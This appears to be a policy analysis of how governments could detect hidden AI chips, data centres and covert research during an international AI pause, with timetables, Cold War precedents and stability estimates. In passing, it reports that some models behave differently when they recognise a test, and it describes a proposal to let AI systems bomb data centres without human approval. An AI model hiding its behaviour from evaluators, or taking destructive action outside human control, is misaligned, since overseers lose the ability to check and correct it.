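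Scher and Thiergart estimated how long it would take to design and implement each mechanism. They rated feasibility as "high" if they knew of no major technical obstacle, and "medium" if fewer than 200 experts could probably supply the missing innovation in a year. The table gives some of their ratings.

| Mechanism | Needs the rival's cooperation? | Feasibility | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optical and thermal satellites | No | High | Under 1 year |
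| Human and financial intelligence | Mostly not | High | Under 1 year |
| Registry of chip owners and locations | Yes | High | Under 1 year |
| Joint monitoring of what enters and leaves data centres | Yes | High | Under 2 years |
| Sensors that record what chips are doing | Yes | High | 1 to 3 years |
| Locating chips by how fast they answer distant servers | Yes, for chips the rival controls | High | 2 to 4 years |
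| Tamper-resistant processors that check each chip's work | Yes | Medium | 2 to 5 years |
| A data centre that both sides trust, for rerunning workloads | Yes | Medium | 1 to 6 years |

The estimates assume a political effort like the American response to the attacks of 11 September 2001, but on a global scale. This assumption is easier to meet for satellites and spies, because only the government doing the monitoring needs the political will. Scher and Thiergart made the estimates quickly, have low confidence in most of them and call their assumptions very optimistic.

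These ratings measure how much invention a method still needs, not how much a state would learn by using it. Scher and Thiergart rate optical satellites "high" even though they doubt that images can distinguish AI data centres from other data centres. The rating of "under 1 year" for human intelligence presumably means that agencies already know how to recruit informants. It does not mean that they could recruit one inside a particular secret project within a year.

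### Two Cold War programmes

The United States has twice built a new system to monitor an uncooperative rival, and the dates give a rough idea of how long such work takes.

In September 1947, General Dwight Eisenhower, then Army Chief of Staff, ordered the Army Air Forces to develop a way to detect nuclear explosions anywhere in the world. The organisation set up for this work tried seismic, acoustic and airborne methods during American nuclear tests in the Pacific in spring 1948. Aircraft carrying filters that caught radioactive dust worked best, so the air force began regular patrols before the other methods were ready.

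The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949. Five days later, a filter on a weather aircraft flying from Japan to Alaska picked up radioactive debris. Laboratories analysed the samples, a panel of outside scientists reviewed the findings, and President Truman announced the test on 23 September, 25 days after it took place.

The system therefore made its first detection two years after Eisenhower's order, and the air force barely had it running in time. The CIA had estimated that the Soviet Union would most probably have a bomb in mid-1953. If the air force had planned around that date, it might have missed the test. A government that schedules its AI monitoring around a forecast of its rival's progress would run the same risk.

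The patrols also had to learn what normal conditions looked like. The debris triggered the system's 112th alert, and the air force had attributed the previous 111 to natural causes, such as earthquakes and ordinary changes in background radiation. But officials had a great advantage over anyone looking for a training run, because fresh fission products in those proportions had no innocent explanation.

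President Eisenhower approved the Corona spy satellite in February 1958. The CIA and the air force began launching early the next year, but none of the first 13 flights returned any pictures. In August 1960, a capsule brought back film that covered more Soviet territory than four years of U-2 spy plane flights. Changing the official view of Soviet forces took another year. In June 1961, American intelligence agencies still estimated that the Soviet Union had 50 to 100 launchers for intercontinental missiles. By September, after more Corona missions, they had cut the estimate to between 10 and 25.

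Corona returned its first pictures two and a half years after approval, and a revised estimate came about three and a half years after approval. Its last mission flew in May 1972, the month the United States and the Soviet Union signed the SALT I agreements. By then American analysts had worked with satellite images for more than a decade, and the negotiators knew fairly well what the analysts could count.

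A state that wants to watch AI facilities can skip much of the engineering, since it can buy images far sharper than Corona's. It would still need time to learn to interpret them. The two programmes also succeeded, and other efforts took much longer. The Soviet Union hid the scale of its biological weapons programme for 14 years after the ban took effect, and better equipment alone would probably not have exposed it.

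### A rough timetable

The following timetable combines Scher and Thiergart's ratings with the experience of earlier intelligence programmes. The longer ranges are judgements that could easily be wrong by a year or more. The timetable assumes a government with large intelligence services.

| Part of the capability | What the state has to do | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Images of known sites, trade records and public catalogues | Buy or collect them | Weeks to months |
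| A small team that combines intelligence with export records | Reassign staff who already have security clearances | Months |
| Specialist analysts of AI facilities | Recruit, clear and train them | 1 to 2 years |
| An inventory of the rival's chips | Gather sales records, estimate domestic production and trace resales | 1 to 2 years for a first version |
| Software that can search a whole country for data centres | Collect examples and measure false alarms | 1 to 2 years |
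| New satellites or ground sensors | Design, build and place them | 2 to 5 years |
| Informants in secret projects and access to closed networks | Recruit people and break into systems | Several years, with no guarantee |

The items in the first two rows need little more than a decision. The next three depend mainly on staffing, because few analysts understand both satellite images and AI hardware, and outside specialists would need security clearances, which often take more than six months in the United States. Writing the search software may be quick, since Joshua Clymer published a working classifier on his own, but testing it for false alarms on buildings in the rival's territory would take longer.

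Wasil and colleagues suggest repeated exercises in which one group looks for ways to hide a data centre or a training run and another works out how to find it. A government could hold these exercises before any pause begins. It could also ask its analysts to find data centres in its own country without telling them the locations, much as the air force tested its detectors on American bombs.

The time needed to build a network of human sources is the hardest to predict. The New York Times reported in 2017 that China had killed or imprisoned as many as 20 CIA informants between 2010 and 2012. In 2023 the CIA's director, William Burns, said the agency had made progress in rebuilding its network there, which suggests that the work was unfinished more than a decade after the losses began. An agency needs people in place in chip companies, laboratories and ministries years before its government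 suspects a secret AI project, when it doesn't yet know which of them will matter.

### Why the baseline has to come first

A baseline is a record of what the rival had before the pause, including its chips, its sites and how those sites normally look and operate. If a state starts compiling one only when the pause begins, some of the evidence will already have disappeared.

Tracking chips is the most urgent part. Scher and Thiergart include tracking existing chips among the measures that have to begin early. Fewer than 20 factories make new chips, so a state with access to the manufacturers' records can follow a chip from the start. A chip that has already changed hands is much harder to find, because from a distance it looks like any other computer equipment. Later technology would not solve this, because although manufacturers can build location checks into new chips, someone has to find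 an old chip before adding one to it.

In November 2024 Scher and Thiergart recommended closely tracking resales of H100s throughout 2025. They also proposed giving tax incentives to universities and small companies that move their chips into large data centres, and requiring large computing providers to report where their AI data centres are. The estimates of smuggling up to the end of 2025 suggest that resale tracking, at least, fell well short of what they recommended.

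Delay also increases the number of unrecorded chips that investigators later have to look for. The *AI 2040* scenario assumes that the world's stock of AI chips will grow about tenfold between the end of 2025 and the start of 2029, more than doubling each year. If the same share of chips goes unrecorded, the number to look for also more than doubles with each year of delay.

American export rules generally require companies to keep records for only five years. Nvidia began shipping the A100, the H100's predecessor, in 2020, so exporters may already have discarded some of the records showing who first bought those chips. The government could collect such records now at little cost.

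A baseline inventory limited to the rival's own territory would miss the compute it uses abroad. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, reports that the White House has accused the Chinese company Moonshot AI of training its Kimi K3 model on advanced Nvidia chips in Thailand, accessed through a cloud service. The watching state could ask Thailand or the cloud provider about those chips, so they may be easier to inventory than chips inside China.

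Buildings are easiest to identify before a roof covers their layout, and old satellite images can only partly make up for starting to monitor late. The Sentinel-2 satellites have photographed most of the world's land every few days since 2017, so an analyst who first suspects a building in 2028 can probably find out when the builders cleared the ground. But sharper images exist only for places that a satellite happened to photograph or that a customer requested. A state that expects a pause should therefore order and store sharp images of large construction sites in its rival's territory before it knows which sites matter.

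Clearing innocent sites also takes time. In the earlier example, a detector with a 5% false-positive rate flagged 1,500 innocent sites out of 30,000. A team that could clear ten sites a week would need almost three years to clear them all. If it did this work before the pause, it could then concentrate on new buildings and changes at old ones.

Starting early risks wasted effort because governments may never agree to a pause, but most of this work would be useful anyway. Chip inventories help enforce export controls, and governments want to know how quickly their rivals are building AI capacity.

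### What Washington has, and what it could add

The American government already does some of this work, mostly to enforce export controls. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issues export licences and investigates violations. In *To Win the AI Race, Bolster Export Control Enforcement With Intelligence* (2025), Christian Chung, a former US intelligence officer, called BIS chronically understaffed and underfunded. Chung wrote that intelligence agencies sent it individual reports by email, in briefing books or by phone, often after a violation had taken place. BIS has a unit that reviews intelligence on foreign buyers, but Chung considered the unit's resources scarce and underused.

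Chung proposes that the CIA, the National Security Agency (NSA), the agency that analyses satellite images and the Treasury's financial intelligence office lend the bureau about ten people who already work on AI chips and smuggling. They would sit alongside the enforcement staff, map smuggling routes and identify shell companies before a shipment leaves. Chung argues that agreements between the agencies would be enough, without a new law or budget. The Director of National Intelligence could provide temporary secure offices, but permanent ones would take years.

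Ten people could considerably improve licensing decisions, but they could not search China for hidden data centres and would learn little about the chips China makes itself. The proposal is more useful for starting a chip inventory and giving a few specialists daily practice in combining secret intelligence with trade records.

Chung thinks the main obstacles are institutional. The Commerce Department has to promote American exports as well as restrict them. Intelligence agencies may study a rival's technology, but the United States has long forbidden spying that benefits particular American companies, and the agencies are cautious because they are unsure where the line falls. They also compete with AI companies for experts. Chung wants the White House to make export enforcement a formal intelligence priority and to set up regular exchanges about AI with the Netherlands, Japan, Taiwan and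 South Korea, which produce chips or chipmaking machines.

In August 2026, IFP published a broader plan in response to a July letter in which more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the government to help build the tools to slow automated AI research if necessary. IFP does not advocate a pause, but its 23 recommendations are meant to give the government information and options in case automated research turns out to be dangerous. Three of them concern detection.

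- Intelligence agencies should develop their own means of monitoring compute abroad. They should find out where competitors keep large quantities of it and how they use it, through spies, intercepted signals, satellite and infrared images, and chip accounting.
- The NSA, the CIA and the Federal Bureau of Investigation should set up a joint organisation for Chinese technology targets, with its staff in one place and shared access to raw intelligence. They should also hire private AI specialists to help interpret what they collect.
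- BIS should make sure that American chipmakers know their customers, and use this information to maintain a registry of AI chips.

IFP compares the first task with the way American agencies track nuclear material to support international inspectors. It argues that each party to a verified agreement needs confidence that the other has no large undeclared data centres, so the work is necessary even if the rival cooperates. IFP expects intelligence agencies to do much of the work if AI advances faster than verification technology.

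IFP sets no budget or deadline for the intelligence work, although it asks for at least $84 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's main office for testing AI models. It wants the White House to order the work on Chinese targets in a classified memorandum, which the public might not learn about for years.

The bills IFP supported would help only indirectly. The Chip Security Act would require location checks on AI chips, and the MATCH Act would tighten controls on chip-making machines. Congress had passed neither when IFP published its plan, although IFP expected the MATCH Act to go into the annual defence bill. Whether Congress has since enacted either bill, or funded the intelligence work, is unconfirmed.

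China has not announced a comparable programme either. It has its own spy satellites and a large commercial fleet, Jilin-1, that takes images sharper than one metre per pixel. Its search would also be easier, because so much information about commercial American data centres is public. Chip accounting would be harder for China in one respect, because Nvidia and TSMC hold the most useful sales records and Beijing cannot simply demand them.

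### Would cooperative verification be ready sooner?

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative) concludes that states could verify rules about computations in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. The report's summary table lists this as not possible today but possible after five years of serious work.

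Harack and colleagues' scheme has two main parts. States would build simple verification devices and install them in data centres. They would also set up a data centre that all sides had checked, where they could test claims about a computation without revealing its contents. The scheme is meant to work even under deliberately pessimistic assumptions, for instance that developers can train large models across many small sites with little loss of efficiency and that algorithms improve quickly.

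Scher and Thiergart's ratings imply a similar period, with one to three years for the sensors and one to six for the trusted data centre. Aaron Scher co-wrote both reports, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they were independent. The five years also start only when governments commit themselves, and they have not done so. IFP estimates that barely 50 people worldwide work on technical AI verification.

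IFP recommends that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, pay for prototypes, and compares this with Project Vela, which the agency's predecessor began in 1959 to detect nuclear tests. The first Vela satellites went into orbit in October 1963, a week after the treaty they would help verify took effect. Vela did not need Soviet permission, but devices inside Chinese data centres would need China's, so the United States could fund a prototype but could not put a working system in place on its own.

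A state acting alone could therefore have a basic detection capability several years before a cooperative system was ready, but it would learn much less. Harack and colleagues say unilateral methods can show another state's activities in broad terms, such as its investments in compute and power, but are of limited use for checking particular computations.

Forecasts of when AI systems will do AI research themselves make the delay more serious, and IFP cites several. Sam Altman of OpenAI said in 2025 that his company aimed to have a true automated AI researcher by March 2028. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote in January 2026 that AI might be only one or two years from building its next generation autonomously. In a simple model by METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, the share of AI research tasks that are automated passes 99% in 2032.

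On the rough timetable, a government that started at the beginning of 2027 could have a first chip inventory, trained analysts and tested software by the end of 2028. New sensors would arrive between 2029 and 2032, as would cooperative verification if both sides began at the same time. Most of this would come after automated research begins if the companies are right, but there may be just enough time if METR's model is closer. The companies have an interest in sounding confident, and IFP notes that Epoch AI's measurements showed no recent acceleration in AI capabilities as of August 2026. But forecasts can also be too late, as the CIA's estimate of 1953 was.

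The facilities that states have to find are getting smaller. If algorithms keep improving threefold a year, a training run that now needs 100,000 H100s and 130 MW will need only about 3,700 H100-equivalents in three years. With the expected gains in energy efficiency, those would draw about 1.2 MW, well below the size at which satellites reliably find data centres. IFP thinks efficiency may be improving at least tenfold a year, counting all sources of progress. At that rate, the same run would need only 100 H100-equivalents after three years.

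A rival that wants the most powerful model possible would still use as many chips as it could, and its largest sites would remain visible. But if the pause is meant to keep everyone below a fixed level of capability, a detection system designed around the clusters of 2026 is more likely to be obsolete by the time it is complete.

Advanced AI could also help analysts search images and translate intercepted messages, but it would do less to speed up the recruitment of informants. Scher and Thiergart warn that mechanisms designed for today's adversaries may fail against much more capable AI. A leading cyber power might now assign the equivalent of 1,000 people to its most important operation, but in future it might deploy closer to 100,000 expert-level AI systems. Such systems could help the watching state break into closed networks, but they could also help its rival defend them.

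## Would a detection fallback make a pause last longer?

A detection system that struggles to keep up as training runs become smaller and more efficient could still be worth having if it made a pause last longer. There has been no compute pause to judge by, but the AI Futures Project has estimated how long its own proposed agreement, Plan A, would hold. Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* reports the estimate as roughly a 48% chance of collapse or serious impairment within ten years, or about 6.3% a year if the risk were constant. Plan A lets AI development continue under joint control, and its developers expect a complete halt to be less stable. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* says that even a well-implemented halt would plausibly collapse into a new race within a decade or so.

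The ability to monitor a rival without its cooperation would make a pause last longer if, on balance, it lowered the yearly risk of collapse. If this fallback cut the 6.3% yearly risk by a third, the agreement's chance of surviving ten years would rise from 52% to 65%. The one-third cut is an invented figure, and some effects of a fallback would increase the risk.

### What a fallback could add

The simplest argument that a fallback would make a pause last longer is that satellites and informants keep working after inspectors leave, as they did when New START inspections ended. A rival that knows this has less reason to expel inspectors. The argument assumes that the watching state built up its own sources beforehand and that the rule covers something visible from outside. A fallback does little to enforce a FLOP limit at a known data centre, where only the inspectors could tell training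 from inference.

A fallback might also help a pause survive a rival's temporary refusal of inspections. *The Closing Window* sorts the ways governments could lose the option of restraining AI by how hard each is to reverse. It classes a state's refusal of international verification as reversible, but continued algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse. If a rival shuts inspectors out for a year and then readmits them, a state that kept monitoring the rival in the meantime may not have needed to abandon the pause. However, this monitoring becomes less informative the longer the refusal lasts.

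Governments may also leave a pause because they fear that a rival is secretly ahead. Suppose a government starts with a 20% suspicion that its rival is cheating, and will resume training unless that drops below 10%. If its surveillance would catch 80% of secret projects, finding nothing lowers the suspicion to about 5%, and the government stays in the pause. If its surveillance would catch only 30%, the suspicion falls only to about 15%, and the government leaves even if the rival has not cheated. Surveillance can therefore prevent this kind of exit only if the detection rate is high and leaders believe their analysts' estimate of it. Both sides also need good surveillance, because American satellites over China do not reassure Beijing.

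Finally, a fallback could let a pause begin before full verification is ready. Harack and colleagues think their scheme would be possible after five years of serious work. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026) proposes a system that governments could fit quickly to existing data centres, but the rival would still have to let the equipment in. If algorithms improve threefold a year, the compute needed for a given capability falls 243-fold during a five-year wait. Starting the pause at once might avoid much of that fall.

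The early start assumes that neither side has hidden many chips yet, and that outsiders can check the first rules, such as a halt to new data centres. States could instead start by switching off existing chips, which would be cruder, but they would lose the income from their AI services, making the pause harder to sustain at home.

### Breakout time

Whether a warning comes early enough depends on the rival's breakout time, which depends mainly on what the pause does with existing chips. If the chips keep serving customers, breakout takes little longer than the training run. If the chips are switched off but left in place, the rival also needs time to restart them. If the pause destroys them, the rival needs time to make replacements. Scher and colleagues' estimate of a decade or more applies only if the pause also eliminates the chip supply chain.

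Having fewer chips also slows the research that follows a breakout. In *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work*, the AI Futures Project estimates that an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly develop more capable successors, would go about six times more slowly with a tenth of the compute (80% range: 3.5 to 8 times). Most of the uncertainty comes from not knowing how fast software is improving now.

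A warning after training has finished is much less useful. *The Closing Window* points out that a model may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs to train but only a few to run. The watching state would then have to find clusters far too small to recognise in satellite images.

### How fast the compute requirement falls

Breakout time also shrinks as algorithms improve. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of r each year, then:

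compute needed after t years = compute needed now ÷ r^t

years for a tenfold fall = ln 10 ÷ ln r

If the compute required falls threefold a year, it takes about 2.1 years to fall tenfold. At sixfold a year, it takes about 1.3 years. After a tenfold fall, a project that had needed a cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents, which is hard to hide, would need only 10,000, roughly the size at which satellite detection now starts to fail. *The Closing Window* cites estimates from threefold to 60-fold a year. At 60-fold, a tenfold fall takes less than seven months.

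Koopmanschap and Barten note that lowering the compute threshold to keep pace would put more actors in a position to violate it. A treaty can provide for regular revisions, but under parallel pledges each government would have to lower its own limit and hope that its rival did the same.

A pause might slow the trend by making research harder. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites practitioners who say that many ideas work in small experiments but fail at larger scale, so researchers need large clusters to find out which are worth pursuing. Some of the most important innovations also bring different benefits at different scales. If a pause closed large clusters to these experiments, researchers would have more trouble telling good ideas from bad ones.

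Small experiments would still produce a good deal of algorithmic progress during a pause. Scher cites a study of the algorithmic innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that developers had made around half of them with less than 8 H100-equivalents, or about 10^21 FLOP. Eight H100-equivalents is half the cluster size that the MIRI draft leaves unmonitored, and 10^21 FLOP is a tenth of its monitoring threshold. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find all clusters this small.

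If governments also banned the research itself, Scher informally guesses that effort on frontier AI research would fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level. How much this would slow progress is unclear, because researchers often duplicate one another's work. The table shows how long 10,000 H100s would need to train a model as capable as one that today takes 10^27 FLOP, or eight years on those chips. It assumes effort falls to 10% and compares two possibilities. Progress might slow in proportion to effort, to a tenth of its earlier pace, or only with the square root of effort, to about a third.

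| Algorithmic progress during the pause | Yearly fall in compute needed | Time for a tenfold fall | Training time after 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continues at threefold | 3 times | 2.1 years | 12 days | 71 minutes |
| Continues at sixfold | 6 times | 1.3 years | 9 hours | 4 seconds |
| Slows from threefold to a third of its pace | 1.4 times | 6.6 years | 17 months | 3 months |
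| Slows from threefold to a tenth of its pace | 1.12 times | 21 years | 4.6 years | 2.6 years |

Rates measured over a few years probably cannot continue for ten, and the absurd four-second result is a good reason to expect a slowdown. But even five years at the lowest published rate would cut a site's breakout time from eight years to twelve days. Unless something slows research, a detection fallback would probably lose most of its value within a few years.

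### Ageing chips and newer ones

Hidden chips also wear out. Meta attributed 148 of the 419 interruptions in its 54-day Llama 3 run to faulty GPUs, and another 72 to the GPUs' memory. If each of these faults had permanently disabled a GPU, Meta would have lost about 9% of its GPUs a year. Real losses are probably lower at first, because some chips work again after a restart or repair, but they may rise as chips age. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's scenario expected faster losses, with most GPUs failing after about five years. If half fail every five years, a quarter remain after ten.

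Newer chips, however, would make a rival's site easier to hide because they use less power for the same work. At Scher and Thiergart's rate of 1.6-fold more work per watt each year, the computing load of a 10,000 H100-equivalent site would fall from 13 MW to about 1.2 MW in five years and 120 kW in ten. The rival would benefit only if it could get the new chips.

| Trend | Yearly rate | After 5 years | After 10 years |
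|---|---|---|---|
| Compute needed for a fixed capability | Falls threefold | 1/243 | 1/59,000 |
| The same | Falls sixfold | 1/7,800 | 1/60 million |
| Work per watt of the newest chips | Rises 1.6-fold | 10 times | 110 times |
| Hidden chips still working | 9% fail | 62% | 39% |

If algorithms keep improving threefold a year, the ageing of hidden chips barely matters. A hidden stock that nobody replenishes would lose 38% of its chips in five years, but better algorithms would let the remaining chips do about 150 times as much as the whole stock can do today. If research slowed to a tenth of its pace, chip failures would almost cancel out the gains from better algorithms. After ten years, the remaining chips could do only about 17% more than the whole stock could at the start. Waiting for hidden chips to fail is a sensible plan if governments have also slowed research and cut off replacements.

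### Limits on chip production

Cutting off replacements is the more promising of those two tasks, because new chips are easier to track than old ones. *The Closing Window* mentions that a new process might make chips without enormous factories, but adds that new semiconductor processes have historically taken decades to mature. Koopmanschap and Barten expect secret factories to become feasible if the compute needed falls far enough. Even then, a factory would be larger and easier to find than the data centres it supplied.

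Export controls still work when cooperation is weak, but they can't limit what a rival makes with equipment it already has. If the rival has promised not to expand production, satellites can detect new factories, which are large and slow to build, but they can't detect better yields at existing factories or a switch there from other products to AI chips. If the rival refused inspectors, a freeze on factory construction would therefore be more likely to last than a cap on output.

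Production limits have a drawback for the state that proposes them. If the United States stopped making AI chips while China only pledged to, American leaders would have to rely on their estimates of Chinese production, which are their weakest, to judge whether the United States was falling behind.

### Verifying limits on research

Scher lists 28 mechanisms that could verify or support a ban on AI research, grouped by target. He mainly asks how governments could check compliance within countries that have signed an agreement. The last column is a judgement about which mechanisms would still work if a rival refused access.

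| Target | Number | Examples | What survives a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covert projects | 8 | Whistleblowers, intelligence gathering, interviews, search warrants | Intelligence gathering, informants who can reach another country, and sting operations against suppliers abroad |
| Declared organisations | 12 | Resident auditors, automated code review, registration of research plans | Tests of models that the rival releases, and limits on chip design software and factories in friendly countries |
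| Declared chips | 5 | Reviews of training methods, monitoring of what models are asked to do | Nothing |
| Spread of AI models and methods | 3 | Security for model weights, algorithms and data | Protection of a state's own models and methods |

Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence gathering to be the most effective ways of finding covert projects, and both still work at least partly when a rival state does not cooperate. He suggests offering informants financial rewards and asylum that extends to their families. Asylum would matter more than money to someone exposing a state project, and a government can offer it without the rival's agreement.

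Testing a rival's models could also help. If compute and research are both frozen, models should stop improving, so an unexplained gain is a reason to investigate. But Scher notes that researchers can't reliably predict how training affects capabilities, and that some models behave differently when they recognise a test. A rival can also avoid the tests by keeping its best model secret.

The most serious loss is the ability to detect research that moves from a small cluster to a large one. Under a working agreement, inspectors would check training on monitored chips for new methods. A secret team could still develop an algorithm on a few chips, but using it in any large declared data centre would risk discovery. If the rival refused to cooperate, it could develop the method in secret and then use it in a known data centre.

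Secret research may leave traces when leading researchers disappear from view. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and warned Stalin that they were probably working on a bomb. *The Closing Window* similarly suggests that a government might struggle to recruit top AI researchers without anyone noticing. But if a pause bans most frontier research, researchers everywhere will stop publishing, so their silence will no longer be a sign of secret work.

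The guess that research effort would fall to between 1% and 10% also fits private researchers better than a state project. Prison sentences and lost investment deter people from breaking the law, but not from working on a secret project for the government that enforces it.

Automation would weaken research limits further. Scher explains that once AI systems can do most AI research, a covert project needs chips but hardly any human experts, so fewer people might reveal it. He considers secret data centres the hardest problem for verification, especially if governments reach an agreement only after AI can do most of the research. Research limits were supposed to help a state that was failing to find hidden chips, but once research is automated, enforcing the limits also depends on finding those chips.

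### Could watching make things worse?

A rival may learn from surveillance how to hide. In 1995 American satellites photographed preparations for a nuclear test in India. American diplomats confronted the Indian government, and no test followed. But the confrontation helped Indian officials work out what the analysts looked for, and when India did test in May 1998, American intelligence agencies learned of it from the Indian announcement.

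The case supports being careful about what a challenge reveals, but it is a weak argument against monitoring, because every major power already assumes that satellites photograph its territory. The prospect of a pause may also provoke hoarding by itself. *The Closing Window* warns that states expecting a ban might stockpile chips beforehand. Hiding a project costs money and usually limits its size, which lengthens breakout time, though by less each year if algorithms keep improving.

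False alarms are a more serious problem because they could end a pause that everyone was observing. Suppose again that a fallback removes a third of the yearly risk of collapse, or 2.1 percentage points, but also produces one serious false alarm every four years. If each alarm has a 5% chance of ending the pause, the fallback raises the chance that the pause lasts ten years from 52% to 57%. If each alarm has a 20% chance of ending it, the fallback lowers that figure to 38%. In this example, the fallback helps only if each alarm has less than about an 8% chance of ending the pause.

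Checking each suspicion with a second method would reduce the number of alarms, and raising it privately with the rival would make each alarm less dangerous. But opponents of the pause may still demand its end as soon as an alarm leaks. A rival that hides its military sites for other reasons may also refuse to explain anything.

A fallback may also make leaders less willing to negotiate inspections. If they think satellites show them enough, they may decide that inspectors are not worth the political trouble. The United States and the Soviet Union did not agree to inspectors at missile sites until the INF Treaty, 15 years after SALT I. Moscow had long opposed inspections and would probably have done so without satellites, but American confidence in satellites made it easier to sign agreements that lacked inspections.

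The opposite effect is also possible. A state with a decent fallback can negotiate without rushing into a bad inspection scheme, and its analysts can tell inspectors where to look. Harack and colleagues think that research and policy work now could make later verification agreements cheaper and reduce the security concerns that block them. A government could fund that work along with its satellites, and announce that its participation in the pause will lapse if inspections have not started by a certain date. The deadline would make the pause less stable in the short run but keep up the pressure to replace the fallback with inspections.

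### Idle chips and a faster race

In Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson argues that if Plan A's pause ends badly, it could leave the world worse off than if it had never begun. The plan limits algorithmic progress from about 2030 while the stock of chips keeps growing, about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. Davidson compares these chips to dry wood that people pile up inside a city after stopping a fire at the gates.

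He uses the AI Futures Project's estimate that ten times more compute speeds up an intelligence explosion about fivefold, slightly less than the sixfold figure in the project's later post. If the deal broke down in 2033, the explosion would go 25 times faster than without the plan, so one that would have taken a year would take two weeks. If the deal broke down in 2040, it would go about 600 times faster and take less than a day. Plan A also requires companies to publish new algorithms, including those banned as too dangerous to use, so a defector could adopt the banned ones at once.

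Davidson thinks this makes the pause less stable, because a single secret violation could be decisive within a week. A state that fears such a violation is tempted to act first. How much the risk matters depends on what would have happened without a deal. If an intelligence explosion was already 99% likely to end in human extinction, speeding it up changes little. If limited compute would otherwise have prevented an intelligence explosion, and the risk of extinction was 10%, the stockpile could make things much worse.

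The AI Futures Project proposes making new chips easy to destroy. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes a plan in which the United States would build its new data centres in Mongolia and China would build its own in Canada, where each could destroy the other's without killing people. Each side would also control kill switches in the other's chips. Both would know in advance that if one side broke the deal, the other would eliminate the violator's new compute.

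Davidson sees three difficulties. Detection that takes several days may come too late. Destroying the data centres could also take days if the defector had disabled the kill switches or sent troops to defend the sites. He worries most that leaders would not go through with the destruction, because they would have to accept losing their own data centres, and perhaps the chip factories and robots that by then made up most of the economy. China would have a further reason to hesitate, because its compute would fall from about half of America's to a tenth once only the older chips that each country kept in storage, out of the rival's reach, were left.

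One of his possible fixes is to let highly reliable AI systems bomb data centres without human approval when they detect a violation. This would remove the hesitation but make false alarms far more dangerous. It would also conflict with the agreement Bessent described, to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI.

Davidson's main alternative is to stop building chips and chip factories and let algorithms advance slowly. He leans towards starting this way because governments could add chips later if needed, but would be very reluctant to destroy chips they had already built. He admits that more compute might allow AI systems whose reasoning people can read, which would be safer, and that better algorithms leak to covert projects in a way that chips do not.

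The AI Futures Project accepts that a version of Plan A could limit compute instead of algorithms, and says that version would be easier to enforce. Its post also calls for more study of how often comparable agreements have broken down, so its 48% is presumably a rough guess.

A compute pause has a smaller version of the same problem. Developers can switch chips from serving customers to training within days, and if factories keep running during the pause, the stock grows every year. If production stops, a later race would start with no more chips than there were when the pause began. If 9% fail each year, 39% would remain after ten years, and by the AI Futures Project's estimate an intelligence explosion would then go about half as fast as with the full stock. Any algorithms researchers discovered during the pause would offset some or all of that slowdown.

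The choice matters more for a state that relies on its own surveillance than for Plan A's governments, which would have monitors inside the data centres. Satellites and informants might expose a hidden construction project over several months, but they are very unlikely to detect and confirm a violation within days. Such a state therefore has a strong reason to insist from the start that chip production stop, even though it cannot fully verify that it has.
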